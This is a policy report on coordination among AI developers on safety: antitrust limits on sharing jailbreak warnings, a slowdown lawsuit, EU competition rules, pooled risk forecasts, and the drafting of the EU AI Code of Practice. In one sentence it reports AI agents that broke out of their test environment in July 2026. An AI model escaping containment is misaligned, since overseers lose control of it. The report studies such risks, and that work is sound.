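The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some exchanges of cyber threat information from federal competition law. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025 and later extended it, so a company's lawyers should check that it is still in force and that it covers the information being shared. A jailbreak for biological information, for example, may not count as a cyber threat.

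The agencies offer less guidance on broader cooperation. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The DOJ announced guidance on AI on 3 December 2026, but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's own compliance programme. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) does not list cooperation between rivals among its areas of emphasis.

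On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general then in charge of competition matters at the DOJ, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the DOJ was reportedly considering guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan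 Kanter, who led the FTC and the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Since officials from both administrations agree, companies are unlikely to get one soon.

Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks without one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that existing routes allow more joint work than the debate suggests. But legal uncertainty can also deter lawful cooperation, so Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security.

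There is some evidence of this deterrent effect. Patria.cz's *OpenAI, Google a Anthropic se spojují proti čínským kopiím svých AI modelů*, a Czech summary of the Bloomberg report on copying, reported that companies were limiting what they exchanged because they were unsure what competition law allowed. The sources were unnamed and wanted clearer government guidance, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty.

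Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but several wanted guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. This would suit the Forum, which could describe its categories and permitted uses in detail and ask only about those. Private parties could still sue, although a court might find the DOJ's reasoning persuasive.

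One of the experts cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) to show that good intentions are not enough to justify restricting competition. An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to slow AI development would face a similar objection if companies justified it by claiming that competition itself makes AI dangerous. Companies can justify sharing details of a jailbreak without that claim, since each can make its product safer and continue to compete.

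### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through public statements on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

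Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

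The plaintiffs must show an agreement, because rivals do not break the law merely by holding the same opinion or making similar decisions. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and asking the government for help is normally lawful. A private message setting a common release date would be much stronger evidence. The case was still at an early stage in November, when Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) listed it as a new challenge.

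Even a weak antitrust case can be expensive to defend, and a court may order the companies to hand over their communications. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections only partly cover agreements on pace. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, directs courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. It can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount, if the participants notify the government in advance. The Act does not make an otherwise illegal slowdown lawful.

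### The EU rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of a formal agreement) that restrict competition. EU courts have held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice, and they presume that if a company stays active in the market, it takes account of what it has heard from a rival. An employee who hears a competitor's release plans should therefore object at once, leave if the discussion continues, and make sure the minutes record the objection.

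The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn particularly against exchanging future intentions on prices or output. Sharing technical information about a jailbreak carries much less legal risk, for the same reasons as in the United States. An agreement that does restrict competition can still be lawful if the companies prove that it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves enough competition in the market.

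The Commission has been paying more attention to information exchange in pricing. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the acting head of the Commission's competition department described a large-scale effort on pricing algorithms, and stressed that the Commission could act on an information exchange without proving a formal agreement. Because the remark was about prices, it does not show that a case against safety cooperation is likely. But the same treaty article would apply, and it contains no exemption for AI safety. The AI Office's presence at a meeting would not protect companies that discussed their release dates afterwards.

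### A checklist for a lawful exchange

The following precautions suit a channel such as the Forum's, although a company should have its lawyers adapt them to each country.

- **Keep the scope narrow.** List the permitted subjects and the purposes for which recipients may use the information. "Jailbreaks for biological and cyber risks" is clear enough for an engineer to apply, whereas "AI safety" could include almost anything.
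- **Have counsel present.** A competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend meetings and stop a discussion that turns to business plans. For urgent warnings, the lawyer can approve a standard form beforehand so that engineers can send one at night.
- **Remove commercial detail.** Delete customer names, prices, sales, costs, release dates and training plans. If a warning makes no sense without one of these, an independent intermediary should handle it.
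- **Decide independently.** Each company should choose for itself whether to patch a model, delay it or close an account. If rivals agree to refuse the same customer, an exchange about copying could become an illegal boycott.
- **Keep records.** Save the agenda, the participants, the items shared and any objection. Each company should also record its own reasons for a later decision, which will help if someone accuses it of following its rivals.
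- **Check who is left out.** If non-members face the same attack, denying them the warning may harm competition as well as safety. Publish the conditions for joining and a way to warn outsiders in an emergency.

The last point is a weakness of the Forum's current arrangement, which covers only its six members. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try out sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this expansion.

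### Free riding and embarrassing information

Even a lawful channel may carry too little information, because a company can benefit from its rivals' warnings without sending any. Suppose that preparing a warning costs a company $20,000 in staff and legal time, and saves each of the other five members $10,000. The six companies together gain $30,000 from every warning:

5 × $10,000 − $20,000 = $30,000.

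If each company sends one warning, each spends $20,000 and receives $50,000 worth of help, for a net gain of $30,000. A company that stays silent while the others share gains the full $50,000. If all six companies stay silent for this reason, none of them gains anything.

Repeated contact makes free riding less attractive, since the other members can stop helping a company that never contributes. But they cannot easily tell whether a silent company is withholding jailbreaks or has not found any. Members could rate how useful each warning was, and the Forum's staff could show the board how much each company had contributed. Requiring a minimum number of warnings would not solve the problem, because a company could meet its quota with trivial ones.

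Embarrassment is harder to overcome. A company that reports a failure of its own safeguards, rather than an outside attack, gives rivals something to use against it and perhaps gives a court evidence. In its May brief, the Forum acknowledged that sharing loses value quickly when participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Members are therefore likely to share more through the channel about outside attackers than about their own mistakes. The channel's best-known use so far, against the copying of models, fits this pattern because the members are the victims.

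Aviation has partly solved the problem. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. NASA has no power to punish the people who send reports, and it removes identifying details before releasing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which still reach the authorities.

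AI developers could copy the neutral intermediary, but anonymity would protect them less. Each recipient at the Forum would know that a warning came from one of only five other companies, and the technical details might reveal which. If the danger was not urgent, the intermediary could wait and combine several similar cases to help hide the source. For an urgent failure, such as the agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026, rivals need the details quickly and would soon work out whose agents they were. Developers may not share that kind of warning voluntarily, so a regulator needs the power to demand it.

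## Combining companies' forecasts and agreeing on risk scenarios

The AI Office can demand information from developers, but it also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where many of them discuss safety with it voluntarily. The Taskforce has considered combining companies' forecasts of when AI models will become more dangerous. Regulators need such forecasts because incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. However, a company may skew its forecast if it expects a regulator or a rival to use it, and combining forecasts cannot remove a mistake that all the companies make.

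### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories of the Code of Practice can join the Taskforce, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. Most had joined by February 2026, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). In September the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and few of these are likely to have a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

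In February, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) pointed out that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed. Any forecast by the Taskforce would therefore leave out some of the companies most likely to release a powerful model that anyone can download.

The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year, and members can ask for more. The Taskforce met four times in its first six months, on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July 2026. Companies had therefore been discussing the Code with the regulator for more than four months before the AI Act Advisory Forum, where civil society has seats, first met in June.

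A handbook called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and its list of members. The AI Office also publishes a summary of each meeting, leaving out commercially confidential material. Members can comment on draft guidance, but this does not replace the AI Office's public consultations.

Werner likens the Taskforce to the permanent task force under the EU's code on disinformation. That group includes fact-checkers and other non-profits, because they can sign the disinformation code. Only current or future providers of general-purpose models can sign the AI code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so outsiders can take part in the Taskforce only by invitation.

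Members disagreed about how large a majority should be required to invite an outside expert. The threshold matters because the leading developers could vote together. If seven developers in a group of 21 opposed an expert, the other 14 members would have just enough votes to approve the invitation under a two-thirds rule, but would be two short of the 16 needed under a three-quarters rule.

Companies are legitimately cautious because a guest may hear confidential information, but the chair can address this by admitting the guest to only part of the meeting. Letting the AI Office invite experts after hearing members' objections, and publishing the experts' names, would be better than letting companies vote on who may question them.

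### What the companies would forecast

For risk tiers that depend on capabilities, Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires each provider to estimate when it will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. The provider can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account an aggregate forecast, which combines the separate forecasts of several companies or experts into one estimate.

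In March the Taskforce discussed how to produce an aggregate forecast. Under the proposal, members would answer the same questions twice a year, and the organisers would pool the answers without revealing who gave which. A company that expected to reach a tier in three years would then learn if its rivals expected to reach it in nine months, and might recheck its assumptions or start work on safeguards earlier.

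The companies would first have to agree on what they were forecasting, because each sets its own risk tiers. One developer's tier might begin when a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another's when it can help a trained biologist design a new one. If each company made forecasts about its own tier, the average would mean very little. The organisers could instead ask about a result that outsiders can check, such as whether any model will beat a team of specialists on a named test by a given date. But developers can train models to do well on a particular test, so the organisers would need to replace it from time to time.

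Anonymity would protect companies from each other and from the public, but less so from the AI Office, because signatories must give it their unredacted safety frameworks, which contain each company's own estimate. The AI Office could usefully compare these estimates with the anonymous answers. If three companies anonymously forecast that a tier would be reached within two years, but no company forecast this in its framework, the AI Office would know that some companies had given it a different estimate from the one they gave the pool.

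Companies may also have become more guarded since March, when the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It gained that power on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that puts the chance of reaching a new tier at 60% may now expect the AI Office to ask what safeguards it has ready. That would be a sensible use of the forecast, but it gives the company a reason to report 30% instead. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by promising that early forecasts will lead to discussions about planning and never count as evidence of a breach.

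### Three ways to combine seven answers

Imagine that seven providers estimate the chance that some company's model will reach a new risk tier within a year. They answer 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60 and 80%. The organisers could combine these answers in several ways:

- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by seven.
- The median is the middle answer when they are in order.
- The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The organisers convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25. They multiply the seven odds together, take the seventh root, and convert the result *o* back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*).

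The table shows the results when the last company reports 80% and when it reports 20%. The final column shows the lowest and highest results that this company could produce by reporting anything from 0.1% to 99.9%.

| Method | Last company reports 80% | Last company reports 20% | Range it could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34% | 26% | 23–37% |
| Median | 25% | 20% | 20–25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 31% | 24% | 12–50% |

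The geometric mean of odds is the easiest for one company to manipulate, because it gives great weight to answers near 0 or 100%. If a company changes its answer from 1% to 0.1%, the mean moves as much as if it had changed its answer from 50% to 9%. This weighting makes sense if forecasters give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence, but not if a company gives one to influence the result. The organisers could limit such manipulation by treating any answer below 2% as 2% and any above 98% as 98%.

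The median is the hardest to manipulate, but it can discard important information. The company that answered 80% may have a model in training that is already close to the tier, yet the median would have been the same if it had answered 26%. The organisers should therefore also publish some information about the spread, such as the fact that two of the seven companies put the chance above 50%.

The wording of the question can matter far more than the method. Suppose each company had estimated the chance that its *own* model would reach the tier, which is closer to what Measure 1.1 requires. The mean of 34% would then describe an average company, but the public would care more about the chance that at least one of the seven gets there. That chance cannot be lower than the highest single answer, 80%. If the companies' chances were independent, it would be

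1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.20) = 97%.

So the same seven numbers could mean that a dangerous capability is either fairly unlikely or almost certain within a year, depending on how the companies interpreted the question.

### How a departure can reveal an answer

The European Commission says signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. The February newsletter counted 29 signatories, but by September there were 22, including xAI. Accexible, for example, was on the Commission's list in April but not in September. It is unclear whether such companies withdrew or the Commission removed them, but anyone can compare the lists to see which ones have gone.

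This is a problem for an anonymous forecast if the organisers publish the mean. In the example, the exact mean is 34.3%, so the seven answers add up to 240. If the company that answered 80% leaves and the other six repeat their answers in the next round, the new mean is 26.7% and their answers add up to 160. Anyone can subtract one total from the other and find that the missing company had answered 80%. The same method would reveal the answer of a company that joined.

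Rounding the published figures does little to hide the missing answer. If the organisers publish 34% and then 27%, that answer must still lie between about 70% and 82%, which is enough for rivals to infer that the company expected the tier soon. The subtraction is less reliable if the other six companies change their answers. If each had raised its answer by two percentage points, the subtraction would give 68% instead of 80%.

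The median gives away less. It would fall from 25% to 22.5%, which reveals only that the departing company had answered above 25%.

When a company leaves, organisers should not publish earlier rounds recalculated without it, even to keep the series consistent, because this would remove the main source of uncertainty for anyone trying to work out that company's forecast by subtraction. It would be safer to publish only a broad range, such as 20–30%, in the first round after the membership changes. If fewer than about five companies remain, even a range might reveal too much, and the organisers should stop publishing.

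### Mistakes that averaging cannot remove

Averaging forecasts works well when forecasters make different mistakes. If one company is too optimistic about its next model and another too pessimistic, their errors partly cancel. But companies may make the same mistake, because they use the same tests, hire from one another and read the same research.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let *n* be the number of forecasts, and let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. Variance measures how widely the errors spread. If every forecaster's errors have the same variance, then

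variance of the average's error = variance of one forecast's error × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the *n* errors. This variance is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, with each covariance *r* times as large as an individual variance. Averaging divides the sum of the errors by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*².

If seven companies' forecasts have unrelated errors, the variance of their average is one-seventh, or 14%, of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 57%, so the seven forecasts reduce variance about as much as 1.75 independent ones would. Adding more companies would barely help, since even 100 forecasts with the same correlation would leave 50.5% of the variance.

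The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero over many questions. If every company consistently predicts that capabilities will arrive a year later than they do, the average will also be a year late, however many companies take part. An organiser should therefore look for forecasters who rely on different evidence, such as academic testers or companies that use AI, before adding another developer.

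### How accurate have experts been?

Past forecasts suggest that shared errors about AI can be large. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. On average, the experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard. One unlikely outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament.

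In a 2025 study of biological risk, the institute found a similar error in experts' forecasts. The typical expert expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems until after 2030, but researchers who ran the test found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This was the 322-question test that the Frontier Model Forum's research fund had helped pay for. Regulators who relied on the typical forecast would have expected about five more years to prepare.

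These studies do not show how well developers would predict the abilities of their own models. Company staff can see unreleased models, so they should have an advantage over outside experts, at least in forecasting the next few months. But they also have more to gain from a particular answer. The only way to find out which effect is stronger is to record their forecasts and compare them with what happens.

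One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the tier arrives within the year, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64, so lower is better. One question is too few to judge forecasters by, but if members answered ten questions twice a year, an organiser would soon have enough results to see whether the companies' forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The Taskforce could publish the group's score and give each company only its own.

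### Asking experts which safeguards work

Experts' judgments about safeguards are harder to check, because nobody can observe the disasters that a safeguard prevented. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological and similar threats.

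Reporting incidents and sharing security information was the best-rated measure across the four areas, and 70–91% of respondents thought it would be effective. Risk assessments before release followed with 70–86%, and independent audits before release with 62–87%. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

Only six of the 76 respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, while 40.8% were academics and 39.5% worked for non-profits. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that industry was underrepresented. Six people could not have changed the main results much. For example, if 61 respondents (80%) supported a measure and none of the six did, excluding the six would raise support to 87%.

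The survey's six industry experts are too few to show whether industry experts as a group disagree with academics, or about which measures. Such disagreements matter because engineers who run a filter every day know how often it blocks harmless requests and how quickly users find ways around it. A multi-stakeholder body that repeated the survey should recruit enough company staff to report their answers separately, without letting them dominate the total.

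The choice of measures may also have influenced the results. Uuk and colleagues drew up the list from published recommendations and refined it after 15 people at an AI safety conference rated 37 earlier candidates. They looked for measures that could plausibly lower risk, so it is unsurprising that respondents approved of many of them.

The ratings also assume that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well, and that competent regulators supervise them. The 70–91% who favoured incident reporting and information sharing were therefore not endorsing a voluntary channel like the Frontier Model Forum's, where a company can choose what to withhold. A body that wants to know whether a voluntary version would work has to ask about it separately.

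### A shared scenario for harmful manipulation

A regulator who knows only that a model is forecast to become more persuasive cannot tell how much harm would follow. Companies can connect the forecast to the harm with a risk scenario, which describes each step from the model's ability to the eventual damage. If several companies use the same scenario, they can also see exactly where they disagree.

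In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, the leading candidate is ahead by 20,000 votes. A hostile group uses a language model to run fake social media accounts that hold personal conversations with that candidate's supporters. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Who has evidence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The accounts contact 2 million supporters | Developers and social media platforms | Count how many fake accounts a tester can run before anyone notices |
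| Conversation | 20% reply, or 400,000 people | Platforms | Study reply rates in fake campaigns that platforms have already shut down |
| Persuasion | 5% of them switch to the rival, or 20,000 | Academic researchers | Compare volunteers who talk to the model with volunteers who do not |
| Persistence | 40% of those still hold their new view on election day, or 8,000 | Academic researchers | Ask the same volunteers again a month later |
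| Harm | The lead shrinks by 16,000 votes | Election authorities | Compare the change with the margins in past elections |

The last number is twice the 8,000 because each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In this version the campaign falls 4,000 votes short of a tie. If the model were twice as persuasive and nothing else changed, the margin would shift by 32,000 votes and the other candidate would win.

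The assumption about persistence has some support. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that, in an experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, about 40% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with an AI model remained after a month. But study participants may pay more attention than voters who receive a message from a stranger, and people who change their opinion don't always change their vote. The reply rate is more uncertain, and platforms are the best source for it, so a group made up only of AI developers could not complete this scenario.

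The result is also very sensitive to error. If each of the first four assumptions could be off by a factor of two, the change in the lead could be anywhere from 1,000 to 256,000 votes, so a company should not present 16,000 as an estimate of the danger. The scenario is more useful for deciding what to measure and where to intervene. For example, a developer that blocked 90% of the fake accounts would cut the effect to 1,600 votes, and it could test that safeguard without experimenting on real voters.

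Before running such a test, the companies should agree on what counts as failure. They might decide that a safeguard fails if a tester can run 1,000 accounts for a week without detection. Without an agreed threshold, a developer whose safeguard missed 3,000 accounts could argue afterwards that the number was acceptable.

After a model's release, data on its use can replace some of the assumptions. At the Taskforce's July meeting, the AI Office explained how analysis of this data could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In this scenario, a developer could search its logs for groups of accounts that send similar political messages. But it would find nothing if the hostile group had downloaded another company's model and run it on its own computers.

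### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

Some developers ask whether their safeguards are still worthwhile when attackers might use a less careful company's model instead. A marginal-risk clause in a safety framework lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without adequate ones. The rationale is that the company should consider the risk it adds, which may be small if the danger already exists.

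OpenAI included such a clause in its April 2025 framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

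The Taskforce discussed these clauses in July. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), adds that a company would have to document which rival model it was using for comparison, and that the AI Office could reject its evidence. CADE does not mention those details. The German article also says the AI Office has not yet chosen a method for deciding whether a rival's model is really less safe.

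The clauses have a reasonable purpose. If a rival's model is free to download and can help anyone make a pathogen, a company that blocks the same help mainly sends dangerous users elsewhere, while its filters still inconvenience legitimate biologists. But the added risk can be larger than it seems, because not every attacker will use the first available model.

For instance, suppose that 100 people want to make a pathogen. Each has a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 0.1% chance without one. If 40 of them use the rival's unprotected model, the expected number of successes is

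40 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.001 = 0.46.

Now a second company removes its safeguards, and 30 of the remaining 60 use its model because it is easier to use or available in their language. The expected number becomes

70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.73.

The second company has increased the danger by more than half, even though a dangerous model was already available. To show that its model adds little risk, the company would need evidence about who uses each model, as well as a comparison of what the models can do.

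Small increases can also accumulate. If seven companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each adds 10% to the existing risk, the total risk almost doubles (1.1⁷ = 1.95). Each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every company to measure the increase relative to the level of risk before the first company relaxed its safeguards.

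Companies should not be able to invoke a marginal-risk clause on the basis of a forecast either. If the Taskforce's pooled estimate put the chance of a rival reaching a new tier at 60%, a developer might want to prepare weaker safeguards in advance, treating a warning as a reason to take more risk. The clause should apply only after a rival has released its model and independent testers have confirmed that the model has the dangerous ability and that its safeguards fail.

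The AI Office also has an option that a competing company lacks, because the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model on the EU market, or withdraw it, even if the provider has not signed the Code. A company that wants to use a marginal-risk clause should therefore have to send the AI Office its evidence about the rival's model first. If the AI Office can get the rival to fix the model, other companies no longer have a reason to relax their safeguards. This would not work for a model that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall the copies, and the argument for the clause is strongest in that case. Even then, the exemption should cover only the ability that the downloaded model provides, and it should expire on a fixed date unless the company can show again that its safeguards make no difference.

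## Writing safety rules with the companies they will bind

Many of the companies that now discuss the Code of Practice in the Signatory Taskforce also helped shape it. Between September 2024 and July 2025, independent experts wrote the Code while nearly 1,000 participants commented on it. Model providers also met the drafters in workshops that other participants could not attend. Campaigners argue that this access let large technology companies weaken the Code, but the Commission denies favouring anyone.

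### How the drafting worked

No EU law prescribes how to write a code of practice, as Torchio and Goodger point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), so the Commission could design the process largely as it liked. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, but only for models that pose systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence and did not allow them to have financial interests at stake.

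The table combines dates from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page with the deadlines for written comments.

| Text | Published | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, including Christmas and New Year |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The AI Act had called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, so it came about ten weeks late.

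Participants could comment in working group meetings and in writing. The AI Office received 427 submissions to its opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. At two hours each, reading and weighing the 354 responses would have taken 708 hours, or about 54 hours for each of the 13 drafters. They had three weeks between the end of the comment period and the publication of the second draft. Oliver and colleagues warned readers that if something had not changed, they might not have got to it yet. Under such time pressure, whoever summarises the comments has a lot of influence over which ones the drafters notice.

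Providers also met the chairs in workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the fourth round followed in late March 2025.

### What providers could tell the drafters

The Commission justified the workshops by describing providers as the "main addressees" of the Code. Providers know how long a test takes, what a safeguard costs and how their staff would react to a new rule. They also have secrets they could not discuss in front of 1,000 people.

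One change in the second draft shows why this knowledge matters. The first draft required a provider's safety report to match the internal documents it had used to decide whether to release a model. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risk before it began. The drafters dropped the requirement and instead asked providers for the reasoning behind the release decision. They did not say whether the respondents worked for providers, but people who have worked inside a large company are the most likely to foresee this problem.

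The drafters could also reject a weak objection because they had enough technical knowledge of their own. Some respondents complained that estimating the computing power needed to train a model before training began would be an extra burden. The drafters replied that training is so expensive that a company is unlikely to start without an estimate.

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but critics of the process were more concerned about who could speak to the drafters directly.

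### The complaint about privileged access

The most detailed criticism is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl published in April 2025. The two campaign groups interviewed participants, several anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states.

The AI Office reportedly approved nearly 400 organisations to take part but gave about 350 of them no access to the provider workshops. US companies made up nearly half of those invited. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the workshops, but sources said other participants never received them.

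In the large online meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Even if every question came from a different organisation, only about one organisation in 40 would have got an answer at each meeting. Civil-society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said organisers told the groups that only minor changes were possible by then.

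The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim was wrong, because the Commission's own web page described the provider workshops as an addition to the meetings open to all participants. The Commission could instead have argued that unequal access was justified.

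The events of the last months are less certain. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that leading US companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year and may have been well informed, but the article offers no documents or named sources for this claim.

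Torchio and Goodger also report that people in the working groups saw a loss of transparency from around the third draft. They thank experts from the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their help. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted staff of the same two organisations, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. However, Torchio and Goodger are less critical than Corporate Europe Observatory, and they think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully.

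### Consultants with provider clients

The campaigners also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. The Commission had hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave Wavestone a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The corporate members of CEPS, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included all the largest US technology companies.

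According to insiders, the consortium collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. No one has shown that it distorted any of them. But a summary can weaken a criticism without misstating it, for example by reducing 30 detailed objections to "some stakeholders expressed concern". Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest and were "not illegal", though they might be politically problematic.

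In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera, and that the Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that could harm performance of the contract. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the campaigners' claim that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

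The complaint had a precedent. In November 2020 the previous Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about conflicts of interest before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

It is unclear whether the complaint about the Code's consultants led to an inquiry. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three ongoing AI inquiries, none about the consultants. One began in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts providers from recording some of the energy data that the Act requires (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

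### Discrimination leaves the list of risks

The second draft required providers of the most advanced models to assess five risks. Four resemble the four in the final Code, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy violations and major accidents.

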